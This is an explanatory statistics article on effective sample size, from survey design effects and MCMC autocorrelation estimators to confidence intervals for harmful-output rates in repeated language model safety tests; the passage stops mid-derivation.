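# Effective sample size and the estimation of harmful-output rates from correlated model responses

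## What does an effective sample size measure?

The effective sample size of a set of observations is the number of independent observations that would estimate the same average with the same variance. Correlated observations contain overlapping information, so a thousand of them may estimate the average only as precisely as a few hundred independent ones. The idea comes from geophysics and survey research. It matters for safety tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these tests often collect many responses to the same prompt or to very similar prompts.

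A typical test starts with a set of prompts, many of which ask for dangerous help. A language model generates its responses partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer to the same prompt the next time. Testers therefore often send each prompt several times. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each response harmful or not, and the testers report the share labeled harmful. This share estimates the harmful-output rate, p, which is the probability that the judge labels a response harmful for a stated set or population of prompts.

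Suppose a test collects 25 responses to each of 200 prompts, 5,000 in all, and the judge labels 100 of the responses harmful. The observed share is 2%. How far could that be from the true rate?

### The standard error under independence

Score each response 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 if not. The average of the n scores, ȳ, is then the share of harmful responses. A single score has expected value p and variance p(1 − p). If the scores are independent, so that one response's label gives no information about another's, the variance of the average is

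Var(ȳ) = p(1 − p) / n

If the testers repeated the whole test many times, the share would vary slightly from one run to the next. Var(ȳ) is the average squared distance of those shares from p, and its square root is the standard error. For the 200-prompt test, using 2% for the unknown p, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed share, here from 1.6% to 2.4%. If the test were repeated many times with independent scores, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Far fewer may contain it when the 5,000 scores are correlated, because the intervals are then too short.

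### From pairwise covariances to n_eff

Covariance measures how much two scores vary together. If two responses each have probability p of being harmful, their covariance is the probability that both are harmful minus p², the probability that both would be harmful if they were independent. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p) gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1.

The variance of an average is the sum of all pairwise covariances divided by n squared, whether or not the scores are independent:

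Var(ȳ) = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The double sum runs over all n² ordered pairs of scores, including the n pairs that match a score with itself. The covariance of each self-pair is the variance, p(1 − p). If the scores are independent, only the self-pairs contribute, and the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n.

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number that makes the simple formula right again when the other pairs do contribute. It satisfies Var(ȳ) = p(1 − p)/n_eff, and if every score has the same variance, solving for it gives

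n_eff = n² / (sum of all n² pairwise correlations)

where each self-pair counts as 1. (Samples with unequal weights have an effective sample size of their own, with a different formula.)

For two responses with correlation ρ, the four entries in the correlation matrix add up to 2 + 2ρ, so n_eff = 4/(2 + 2ρ) = 2/(1 + ρ). This is 2 if the responses are independent and 1 if they are identical, since the second then adds nothing. With n identical responses, all n² correlations are 1, so n_eff = n²/n² = 1. *Effective sample size*, an online tutorial by Jones, gives this limit as zero, which cannot be right, because any number of copies still contains one observation.

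Negative correlation raises n_eff above the actual number of responses, because an error in one response tends to offset an error in another. At ρ = −0.5, the two responses are worth four independent ones. Zięba (2010) points out in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* that n_eff can take any value from 1 upward. When harmful responses are rare, however, negative correlation can raise the n_eff of a pair only slightly. The probability that both are harmful cannot fall below zero, so their correlation cannot fall below −p/(1 − p). At p = 2%, that limit is about −0.02, and the pair is worth at most 2.04 independent responses.

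In a larger sample, weak negative correlations can add up over many pairs. Survey designers create them by stratifying, which means fixing in advance how many observations come from each part of the population. According to Kish and Frankel, the resulting negative correlation lowers the variance, while sampling in clusters brings larger, positive correlations that raise it. Testers who fix the number of prompts about weapons and about fraud are also stratifying, so the riskier topic can't make up a larger share of the sample by chance.

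Positive correlation is the more common problem, and it can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, using 8,830 responses to 350 recurring prompts. It reports a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt, which lowers the effective sample size to about 1,716. Standard errors grow with the square root of n/n_eff, so the audit's published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect kept the same direction after the correction.

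### Serial and grouped dependence

The 5,000 scores from the 200-prompt test form 25 million ordered pairs, far too many to estimate a separate correlation for each. We therefore have to assume a pattern that describes the correlations with a few numbers, and two patterns cover most cases.

In serial dependence, the observations form an ordered sequence, and the correlation between two of them depends on how many steps apart they are. Today's temperature, for example, predicts tomorrow's better than next month's. Zięba traces the variance formula for such sequences to a 1935 paper by the geophysicist Julius Bartels. *The "effective" number of independent observations in an autocorrelated time series*, published by G. V. Bayley and John Hammersley in 1946, gave the idea roughly its present name. According to Zięba, that paper's approximate formulas were wrong by a factor of two. Zięba also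 found the same quantity under about ten names in meteorology, acoustics and other fields, whose researchers had mostly not read one another's work. The modern version for Markov chains, random sequences in which each value depends on the one before, uses a sum of correlations called the autocorrelation time.

In grouped dependence, the correlation between two responses doesn't depend on their order. It is ρ, the intraclass correlation, if they belong to the same group and zero otherwise. A group may be all the responses to one prompt, or to a family of prompts written from one template.

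Survey researchers worked out this case because interviewers save travel by questioning many households in a few places, and neighbours tend to be alike. Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling* defined the design effect as the true variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Dividing n by the design effect gives n_eff. In *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975) calculated design effects for dozens of variables in each of eight surveys from five countries. Maurice Kendall, who directed the World Fertility Survey, wrote in the foreword that one should expect intraclass correlations between zero and 0.2 in practice.

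Even correlations of that size can greatly reduce the effective sample size, as counting pairs shows. In the 200-prompt test, each prompt has 25 × 24 = 600 ordered pairs of different responses. That makes 120,000 pairs within prompts, less than half a percent of the 25 million total. If each of these pairs has a correlation of 0.1, together they add 12,000 to the 5,000 from self-pairs. The effective sample size is then 25,000,000/17,000, or about 1,471, and the confidence interval widens to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same group size and correlation as an illustration and also finds that n_eff is about 0.29 of n.

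The effect of a 0.1 correlation on n_eff depends on how many pairs of scores share it. If the same 5,000 scores form a sequence, with a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours and none between scores further apart, only the 4,999 neighbouring pairs are correlated. Counted in both orders, these pairs add just under 1,000 to the sum, so n_eff is about 4,167.

Adding responses to a single group soon helps very little, because a group of n responses has n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many human votes it takes to tell two models apart, solves this formula for the n needed to reach a given n_eff. At ρ = 0.1, matching five independent responses takes nine correlated ones, matching nine takes 81, and no number is enough to match ten. The study's votes came from Arena, a site where people compare model answers. Few prompts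 recur there, so allowing for correlation within prompts left the variance practically unchanged.

Counting repeated measurements of one thing as independent evidence is an old mistake, which ecologists, following Stuart Hurlbert, call pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites his warning alongside Kish's design effect and a recent argument by Miller against pooling repeated answers to test questions. It uses the scenario rather than the single response as its unit of analysis.

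### One effective sample size per estimate

A dataset has a separate effective sample size for each quantity estimated from it. Kendall similarly objected to treating the design effect as a single number, calling it "a set of quantities, one for each variable under estimate".

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) is a good example, though it concerns commerce rather than safety. Żatuchin put 120 prompts like "best estate agent in Warsaw" to four models, five times each, and recorded whether each of the 2,400 responses named an individual professional. The n_eff was 407 for that outcome and 396 for a narrower one, whether the response named somebody on a list he had compiled. The differences between markets were larger. The design effect was 2.31 for Poland and 8.86 for the Baltic states, so 600 Polish responses were worth about 260 independent ones and 780 Baltic responses only about 88.

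Comparisons between models are different again. All four models answered the same prompts, and the variance of a difference between two averages is

Var(ȳ_A − ȳ_B) = Var(ȳ_A) + Var(ȳ_B) − 2 Cov(ȳ_A, ȳ_B)

A prompt that tends to draw a name from one model tends to draw one from the others too, so the covariance is positive and the last term reduces the variance. The correlation therefore makes the gap between models more certain, even though it makes each model's own rate less certain. Żatuchin accordingly warns that the usual correction for grouping would adjust the uncertainty of these comparisons in the wrong direction.

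"The harmful-output rate" can mean the rate on the prompts tested or the rate across the wider population of prompts they came from. Suppose that in the 200-prompt test, all 100 harmful responses came from four prompts that failed every time, while the other 196 never failed. The estimate for the wider population has an effective sample size of 200, since each prompt's 25 scores are identical, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.9%. The estimate for these 200 prompts has no sampling error if the four always fail and the rest never do, because another run would give 2% again. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions in its guidance AI 800-3, and calculates the two differently.

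Kaur found a published result in which the unit of counting matters just as much. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response that the judge rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response from the card, though it is nearer to what a user would experience. An effective sample size for one of these rates would be no use for the other.

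The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. Zięba gives a separate effective number for estimating the variance of the observations themselves, calculated from squared correlations. For a sequence of 1,000 values in which the correlation between two values halves with each additional step between them, his formulas give an effective sample size of about 333 for the mean and about 599 effective degrees of freedom for the variance.

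### Variance and bias

ȳ is an unbiased estimate of p even when the responses are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Correlation changes only the spread of ȳ, so replacing n with n_eff leaves the reported 2% unchanged and widens the interval around it.

A large n_eff does not correct errors that all the responses share. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, an observed 2% corresponds to a true 4%, and even a million independent responses would only give a very narrow interval around the incorrect 2%.

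Unrepresentative prompts cause a similar problem. Kaur compared the text of two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts and 0.057 between the test prompts and the real queries. This gap means that a harmful-output rate from these benchmarks, at any effective sample size, cannot simply be taken as the rate in everyday conversation. It does not show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use.

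## How is effective sample size computed for a Markov chain?

Most methods for estimating an effective sample size from a sequence come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of techniques for sampling from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. An MCMC program generates a Markov chain whose values follow that distribution, called the target, in the long run. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, for example, proposes a random move from the current value and either makes the move or repeats the value, with probabilities that lead the chain towards its target. Once one value has the target distribution, every later value has it too, and the chain is stationary. Users normally discard the early values, when the chain may still be far from the target. A chain mixes well if the correlation between its values fades within a few steps, and badly if this takes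 hundreds of steps.

### The autocorrelation time

Let y₁ to yₙ be draws from a stationary chain. Every draw then has the same mean and the same variance, σ², and the covariance of two draws depends only on the number of steps between them, called the lag. Write ρₖ for the correlation at lag k. In a chain of length n, there are n − k pairs of draws that lie k steps apart, and each pair counts twice in the double sum of covariances. The variance of the average is therefore

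Var(ȳ) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. This is exact. Two more assumptions make it simpler: the autocorrelations must have a finite sum, and n must be much larger than the lag at which they become negligible. The factor 1 − k/n is then close to 1 wherever ρₖ matters, and the bracket becomes the integrated autocorrelation time,

τ = 1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ

with k now running from 1 to infinity. The variance is about σ²τ/n, so n_eff = n/τ.

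None of these steps uses the Markov property, so the formula holds for any stationary sequence whose autocorrelations decay fast enough. Repeated responses from a language model may not form such a sequence. A confidence interval also requires the average to be approximately normally distributed. *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Geyer, 1992) uses a theorem by Kipnis and Varadhan to justify this. The theorem applies to any stationary, reversible chain that can reach all parts of its target distribution, provided that the sum of autocovariances is finite. A chain is reversible if it has the same statistical behaviour run backwards as forwards, as Metropolis–Hastings chains do by construction.

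Suppose ρₖ = 0.9ᵏ, as in a first-order autoregressive sequence, or AR(1), where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh random noise. The autocorrelations add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so τ = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. Ten thousand draws are then equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the standard error is √19, or about 4.4, times what it would be if the draws were independent. The large-n approximation makes little difference for 10,000 draws, where the exact bracket is 18.98. For 100 draws the bracket is 17.2, which makes n_eff 5.8 instead of 5.3. For a general AR(1) coefficient a, τ = (1 + a)/(1 − a).

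Discarding draws, or thinning, reduces the correlation but does not make the estimate more precise. If we keep every tenth draw of the 10,000, the correlation between neighbours falls to 0.35 and τ to 2.07, but the remaining 1,000 draws are worth only 483 independent ones. Geyer proves that thinning a reversible chain never improves precision if we ignore the resources needed to store and process the extra draws. According to the *Posterior Analysis* chapter of the documentation for Stan, a widely used Bayesian modelling program, the only reason to thin is to save memory.

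Both τ and n_eff depend on the quantity being estimated. If the AR(1) values are normally distributed with mean zero, their squares have autocorrelations 0.81ᵏ and a τ of 9.5, so the same 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 1,050 for estimating the average square.

Physics papers often define the autocorrelation time as half of the τ used here. *Multi-Grid Monte Carlo via XY Embedding I* explains that the factor of ½ is purely a convention, chosen so that the integrated time equals the decay time when correlations decay exponentially and slowly. Anyone who combines τ from one paper with the n_eff formula from another can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, the kind of error Zięba found in the 1946 formulas.

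### Why the sum has to stop early

In practice nobody knows the true ρₖ. The usual estimate of the autocovariance at lag k is

γ̂ₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yᵢ₊ₖ − ȳ)

and dividing by γ̂₀ gives the sample autocorrelation, ρ̂ₖ. Since the sum has only n − k terms, n − k might seem the more natural divisor. Geyer recommends n all the same, and Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, found that it made the final estimate of n_eff less variable.

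Putting every ρ̂ₖ into the formula for τ always gives zero. To see why, note that n(γ̂₀ + 2Σₖ≥₁ γ̂ₖ) equals the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) over all i and j, which is the square of Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ). That square is zero because deviations from a sample's own average add up to zero. The sample autocorrelations from lag 1 onward must therefore sum to −½. *A note on the sum of the sample autocorrelation function* (Hassani, 2010) gives this result for any stationary series of two or more values. In the AR(1) example, the true sum is 9, but the computed sum is −½ for every possible dataset, so n/τ̂ is infinite.

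Dividing by n − k prevents the exact cancellation, but the full sum is still unusable because most of its terms are noise. Geyer cites Bartlett's formula, which gives the variance of γ̂ₖ at large lags as about 1/n times the sum of all squared autocovariances. This variance doesn't shrink as the lag grows, while the true autocovariance does. When thousands of these terms are added, the variance of their total error stays about the same however long the chain is.

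For 10,000 draws with ρₖ = 0.9ᵏ, Bartlett's formula gives ρ̂ₖ a standard error of 0.031 at large lags. The true ρₖ falls to that level at lag 33, and all later lags together contribute only 0.56 to the true τ of 19. Ending the sum at lag 33 makes the estimate of τ about 3% too low on average, but it leaves out nearly 10,000 noisy terms. With real data, the best lag to stop at is also unknown, and the estimators differ mainly in how they choose it.

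### Geyer's initial sequences

Geyer's solution is to check for estimates that are impossible for a reversible chain. In such a chain, every autocovariance is a positively weighted mixture of powers λᵏ, where k is the lag and each λ lies between −1 and 1. A negative λ contributes negatively at odd lags, so a true autocovariance can be negative there. Adding the autocovariances at an even lag 2m and the next odd lag makes the contribution of each λ proportional to λ²ᵐ(1 + λ), which is positive and shrinks as m increases. These pair sums must therefore be positive and decreasing, so a negative estimate of one must be due to noise.

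The initial positive sequence estimator follows from this. It adds the ρ̂ₖ in pairs, lags 0 and 1, lags 2 and 3, and so on, with ρ̂₀ = 1. It then adds up the pair sums, stopping just before the first one that is not positive. Doubling this total and subtracting 1 gives the estimate of τ, since the formula for τ counts lag 0 only once.

Suppose the first five pair sums are 1.62, 0.62, 0.12, 0.18 and −0.03. The first four add up to 2.54, so τ̂ = 2 × 2.54 − 1 = 4.08. The rise from 0.12 to 0.18 must be noise as well, because true pair sums only fall. The initial monotone sequence estimator removes such rises by capping each pair sum at the smallest one before it. This changes 0.18 to 0.12 and lowers τ̂ to 3.96. Geyer also gave a convex version, which requires the decline to slow steadily, but thought its small extra gain might not justify the computation.

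Pairing matters most when successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean. If ρₖ = (−0.5)ᵏ, the lag-1 correlation is −0.5, and a rule that stopped at the first negative value would give τ = 1. The pair sums are 0.5, 0.125 and so on, all positive, and give the correct value of ⅓. Ten thousand such draws therefore estimate the mean as precisely as 30,000 independent ones. Other quantities may not benefit. In a normally distributed sequence with these correlations, the squares have autocorrelations 0.25ᵏ, so the same draws estimate the average square only as precisely as 6,000 independent ones. Stan's default algorithm can produce negatively correlated draws, and Vehtari and colleagues warn that a chain is unlikely to beat independent sampling for both the mean and the variance.

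If a chain isn't reversible, the argument for pairs fails. A chain that tends to move in a loop can have long stretches of truly negative autocorrelation, which Geyer's rule would cut off. Vehtari and colleagues add that the values of a single parameter usually don't form a Markov chain even when the full set of parameters does, but they found the rule worked well in practice.

Geyer proves that, for reversible chains, his estimators do not underestimate the variance as the run length goes to infinity, but they sometimes do in runs of ordinary length.

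### Windows, spectral estimators and batch means

Physicists usually prefer to stop the sum at a lag that depends on the estimate itself. The rule comes from Alan Sokal's lecture notes, as described in *Autocorrelation analysis & convergence*, a tutorial for emcee, a Python package that astronomers often use. The sum stops at the smallest W that is at least C times τ̂(W) = 1 + 2 Σₖ ρ̂ₖ, the running estimate over the first W lags. With C = 5, as in the tutorial, and exact autocorrelation estimates, the sum in the AR(1) example would stop at lag 95. The multi-grid paper sets C = 6 but defines the autocorrelation time as half of τ, so its sum would stop at lag 57.

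A longer window omits less of the true sum but adds more noise. Wolff's *Monte Carlo errors with less errors* chooses a window that balances these two errors. If the autocorrelations decay as exp(−k/T), a window of W lags omits a fraction of roughly exp(−W/T), while the random error grows with the square root of W/n. The best window is about (T/2) × ln(n/T). In the AR(1) example, T is 9.5, so the best window is 33 lags, which is also where the correlations become indistinguishable from noise. Since T is unknown, Wolff's program assumes it is some multiple of the integrated time, and the paper advises users to plot τ̂(W) and check that it has levelled off near the chosen lag.

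That assumption fails when a small part of the correlation decays much more slowly than the rest. *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations* (2010) describes this problem in simulations of the forces between quarks, where the tail's time scale can differ greatly from the integrated time. An automatic window then cuts off the sum of autocorrelations too soon. Software such as *pyerrors* (2022) can attach an estimated exponential tail to the measured autocorrelations, but this requires an estimate of the slowest decay time, which may not be detectable in a short chain.

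Spectral estimators gradually reduce the weight of more distant lags. They are named after the spectral density, which splits the variance of a sequence by frequency. Its value at frequency zero is proportional to the sum of all autocorrelations, and so to τ. The Bartlett window multiplies ρ̂ₖ by 1 − k/M up to lag M and by zero after that, while the Tukey window follows part of a cosine curve. The weights also shrink real correlations, so in the AR(1) example, a Bartlett window with M = 100 would lower τ from 19 to 17.2 even if every autocorrelation were known exactly. Another approach fits an autoregressive model with several lags and calculates the spectral density at zero from its coefficients.

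The method of batch means estimates τ without computing autocorrelations. It divides the chain into consecutive batches of B draws, averages each batch, and calculates the variance of those averages. If the batches are long enough to be nearly independent, this variance is about σ²τ/B, where σ² is the variance of the individual draws, so multiplying it by B and dividing by σ² gives τ. Geyer recommends using no more than 10 to 30 batches, and a t-distribution for the confidence interval because the variance estimated from so few averages is uncertain.

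Short batches leave out the correlation across their boundaries. Batches of 100 draws from the AR(1) example give a τ of 17.2, the same as the Bartlett window with M = 100. A version with overlapping batches is closely related to that window. The shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/B, whereas the share missed by a plain cut-off falls exponentially with W. For 10,000 draws of the AR(1) example with the best possible settings, the error in the estimated standard error is about 7% for the window and 12% for batch means, according to Wolff's formulas. For 100,000 draws, it is 2.6% and 5.4%.

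This choice made a visible difference in an example from Geyer's paper. For one parameter in a run of 10,000 draws, the three initial sequence estimators all gave a standard error of the mean between 0.00117 and 0.00118. Batch means gave 0.00114 with 10 batches, 0.00090 with 20 and 0.00109 with 30. The true value is unknown, but changing the number of batches changed the estimate by up to about a fifth.

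### Several chains at once

All the methods so far can work on one chain, and one chain gives no sign of regions it has never reached. Stan therefore combines several independent chains. For M chains of N draws each, the calculation starts with two variances. W is the average variance within a chain (the letter no longer stands for a window), and B is N times the variance of the M chain averages. Together they give an estimate of the variance of the target,

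V = ((N − 1)/N) × W + B/N

The combined autocorrelation at lag k is

ρ̂ₖ = 1 − (W − Aₖ)/V

where Aₖ is the average over chains of each chain's variance times its own sample autocorrelation at lag k. Stan then applies Geyer's initial monotone sequence to these values to obtain τ̂, and n_eff = MN/τ̂. Before any of this it cuts every chain in half, so that a steady drift within a chain shows up as a difference between two halves.

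If the chains agree, V is nearly equal to W, and ρ̂ₖ is roughly the average of the separate autocorrelations. If they disagree, V is larger than W, and ρ̂ₖ cannot fall much below 1 − W/V at any lag. Suppose two of four chains are stuck near 0 and two near 10, each producing 1,000 independent draws with variance 1. Separate estimates would give each chain an n_eff of about 1,000, or 4,000 in total. But W is 1 and V is about 34, so the combined autocorrelation stays near 0.97 at every lag. The combined n_eff is therefore about 2, or about 4 if each chain is first split in half. Vehtari and colleagues say that for chains stuck in separate clusters, the estimate is close to the number of clusters found.

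The square root of V/W is called R̂, and it approaches 1 as the chains agree more closely. Vehtari and colleagues advise running at least four chains and accepting the draws only if R̂ is below 1.01 and the total n_eff is above 400. With four chains split in half, a total of 400 is 50 per half-chain, which in their experience is usually enough for a stable estimate of the standard error.

Extreme values can still make these formulas give misleading results, because a distribution with very heavy tails may have no finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues therefore replace each draw by its rank among the pooled draws from all chains, and each rank by the matching quantile of a normal distribution. The largest draw then gets the highest rank, however large it is. The n_eff of these transformed values is called the bulk effective sample size. It measures how well the chains cover the centre of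 the distribution, but it can't be used directly to compute the standard error of the mean of the original draws.

A chain may cover the centre of a distribution well and the extremes badly. The tail effective sample size is computed from two sets of 0/1 scores, one for whether each draw lies at or below the 5% quantile and one for the 95% quantile. It is the smaller of the two sets' n_eff values. A judge's labels for responses are also 0 or 1. Ranking such data does not change the autocorrelations, because the transformed scores still take only two values, so the bulk and ordinary effective sample sizes are the same.

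### How noisy are the estimates?

Wolff gives an approximate formula for the error of τ̂ itself. In the convention used here, the standard error of τ̂ as a fraction of τ is

√[(4/n) × (W + ½ − τ/2)]

where W is again the number of lags in the window. In the AR(1) example with 10,000 draws, this is about 10% for a window of 33 lags and 19% for emcee's 95. An n_eff of 526 with the longer window is therefore uncertain by about 100 in either direction. The effect on a confidence interval is smaller, since its width depends on √τ: an error of 19% in τ changes the width by about 9%.

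According to the emcee tutorial, Sokal found that his window worked well for chains longer than 1,000τ, while emcee's developers often find 50τ sufficient. With C = 5, the formula gives a relative error for τ̂ from a single chain of about 13% at 1,000τ and 60% at 50τ. The shorter length is defensible for emcee only because the program runs many chains in parallel and averages their estimates.

Geyer tested how often the resulting intervals contain the true mean by simulating an AR(1) sequence of 10,000 values with a coefficient of 0.98, for which τ is 99 and n_eff is about 101. He built nominal 95% intervals with six estimators: the three initial sequence estimators and batch means with 10, 20 and 30 batches. Over 200 simulations, the six estimators' intervals contained the true mean between 87.5% and 91% of the time, less than the nominal 95%. Each percentage has a standard error of about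 two points, which is too large to rank the estimators on coverage alone. Batch means underestimated the variance more often and more severely than the initial sequence estimators did.

Seiffert and Pereira (2024), in *Estimating the Effective Sample Size for an inverse problem in subsurface flows*, ran a similar test on much slower chains. They generated 100 AR(1) chains with τ = 5,000 and 100 with τ = 50,000. After discarding the start of each chain, they kept 2.6 million draws per chain in the first set and 2.7 million in the second, so the true n_eff is 520 for the first set and 54 for the second. The table gives the average estimate per chain, with its standard deviation in brackets.

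| Estimator | True n_eff 520 | True n_eff 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive fit | 523 (23) | 57 (8) |
| Batch means | 490 (116) | 68 (14) |
| Bartlett window | 503 (92) | 66 (12) |
| Tukey window | 476 (92) | 62 (11) |
| Bulk, one chain at a time | 518 (57) | 56 (17) |
| Bulk, four chains together | 514 (30) | 54 (10) |

The comparison favors the autoregressive fit because the data were autoregressive. It also favors the four-chain version of the bulk estimator, which uses four times as much data per estimate. Batch means are the least reliable method in the easier case, where the standard deviation of their estimates is nearly a quarter of the average. In the harder case they overestimate n_eff by about 25%, which would make confidence intervals too narrow.

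Seiffert and Pereira's experiment shows that some common estimators of n_eff improve very slowly, but not that n_eff is impossible to estimate. They conclude that the estimators may not be statistically consistent, meaning that they may fail to settle on the right answer as data accumulate, because the standard deviation of the estimates grew with the length of the chain. For batch means, it grew from 66 at 1.6 million draws to 116 at 2.6 million. But n_eff itself grows in proportion to n, so even if the relative error shrinks like 1/√n, as it should for a good estimator, the absolute error still grows like √n. The relative error of the autoregressive fit fell from 5.5% to 4.5%, and that of the four-chain bulk estimator fell from 7.5% to 5.8%. For batch means it rose slightly, from 22% to 24%, and the Bartlett window did no better.

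Their results on a real problem are more worrying. They used MCMC and pressure measurements to infer how easily fluid passes through each part of a rock. At the location where one of their two samplers had converged worst, the estimated n_eff was 1,104 from the autoregressive fit, 898 from batch means, and 22 from the bulk estimator for four chains, all using the same 19.2 million draws. Seiffert and Pereira suspect that the bulk estimator greatly underestimates n_eff. They argue that the formula should not include differences between chains, since n_eff assumes stationary chains, and that users should check convergence separately.

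They are right about the formula, but the value is low because the chains had not yet agreed. Even after 5.8 million steps, R̂ stayed around 1.2 at some locations, far above the limit of 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues set. Estimators that treat each chain separately miss most of this disagreement. While the chains disagree, neither 22 nor 1,104 measures the precision of the average, though the lower number at least indicates a problem.

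Estimating a single n_eff for several averages at once requires even longer runs. The usual definition compares the determinants of two covariance matrices, one for the individual draws and one for their averages. Dai and Jones (2017), in *Multivariate initial sequence estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo*, report that batch means and spectral methods often overestimate this n_eff unless the number of draws is very large. They propose a version of Geyer's method that underestimates it when chains are long.

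### Chains that miss part of the target

Every estimator calculates variances and correlations from the draws it is given, so a region that no chain has visited cannot affect the result. For example, a target might have two equally likely regions, one centred on −5 and the other on 5. The draws within a region are independent and have variance 1, and the chance of switching regions is one in a million at each step. A chain that starts in the region around 5 has a 99% chance of still being there after 10,000 steps. If it stays there, its sample autocorrelations are close to zero and its estimated n_eff is close to 10,000. The average is near 5 with a standard error of 0.01, although the true mean is 0. Across many such runs, about half would give 5 and half −5, so the real n_eff of a run is about 1.

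The true τ in this example is nearly a million, a hundred times the length of the chain, which violates the assumption that n is much larger than the lag at which correlations become negligible. The draws contain no evidence of this violation. *pyerrors* describes a less extreme case, in which a chain is too short to reveal its slowest movements and its estimated τ is too low.

Running several chains from scattered starting points helps, as long as some of them start in the other region. If each of four chains is equally likely to start in either region, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four start in the same one. If only 2% of starting points lead to the second region, all four chains miss it 92% of the time.

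Geyer and Vehtari et al. draw opposite practical conclusions from this. Geyer preferred one very long run and warned that agreement between short runs can be misleading. His example was the "witch's hat", a distribution with a broad flat brim and a narrow peak, where many short chains can all miss the peak and give nearly the same wrong answer. Vehtari et al. want at least four chains because, in their experience with Stan's users, running separate chains often reveals problems that a single chain would not. Since most computers can now run chains in parallel without taking longer, four long chains seem the better default, though their agreement doesn't prove that they have covered the whole target distribution.

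Geyer's paper includes a mistake of this kind, which he reported in a note added in proof. He had entered the wrong formula for part of a model, so the chain had no proper target distribution to converge to. A run of a million iterations did not reveal the problem.

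## Are repeated outputs of a language model correlated at all?

If testers send a prompt 25 times in separate conversations, the model starts from the same text each time, with no record of its other responses. The responses therefore aren't linked like neighbouring draws of a Markov chain, which are correlated because each one starts from the last. For this reason, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, treats a model's answers to one question as independent, and points out that people can't be tested this way because they remember what they thought before. Yet *The Granularity Gap* reports a correlation of 0.171 between Gemini's responses to the same prompt.

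Whether responses to the same prompt are correlated depends on what would change if the testers ran the test again. They are independent if every run uses the same prompts, and correlated if every run draws new ones.

### One prompt and many prompts

Let pᵢ be the probability that a response to prompt i is harmful. If two responses to that prompt share nothing except the prompt, the probability that both are harmful is pᵢ², so their covariance is zero. A reused random seed or a judge whose standards drift could break this assumption.

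Now suppose that every run of the test draws new prompts from a wider population. Some prompts get harmful responses more often than others, and all repeats of a prompt share its pᵢ. If the first response is harmful, the prompt is probably one of the weaker ones, so the second response is more likely to be harmful too. Averaged over the population, the probability that both are harmful is E[pᵢ²]. Subtracting p² leaves Var(pᵢ) as the covariance, and the intraclass correlation is

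ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

*Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* (Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues, 2016) gives the same result for patients grouped in households or villages. If the observations are independent once we know the group, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. For prompts, ρ is 0 if they all have the same pᵢ and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

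Suppose the harmful-output rate p is 2% and the correlation ρ between responses to the same prompt is 0.3. After one harmful response, the probability that the next response to that prompt is harmful rises to p + ρ(1 − p), or 31.4%. After a harmless response, it falls to 1.4%. These numbers would arise, for example, if 6.4% of prompts drew a harmful response 31.4% of the time and the other 93.6% never did.

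Real prompts differ in this way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, sampling 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. About 20% of single responses were harmful under most settings, but the estimated probability of a harmful response varied by prompt and was practically zero for some.

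### Two variances from the same responses

The law of total variance gives the standard error for each case. It splits the variance of ȳ into the average variance with the prompts held fixed and the variance that comes from drawing different prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the law to language model tests by treating the questions as random draws from a larger population.

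Take J prompts with m repeats each, so that n = Jm. If the prompts stay the same, the scores are independent and each has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance of their average is

Var(ȳ | prompts) = (1/n) × [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The population average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p − E[pᵢ²], which equals p(1 − p) − Var(pᵢ), or p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Randomness in the responses therefore contributes p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n to the variance.

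Drawing different prompts changes the expected value of ȳ, which is the average of the J values of pᵢ. The variance of that average is Var(pᵢ)/J. Since Var(pᵢ) = ρp(1 − p) and J = n/m, this contribution is mρp(1 − p)/n. The total is

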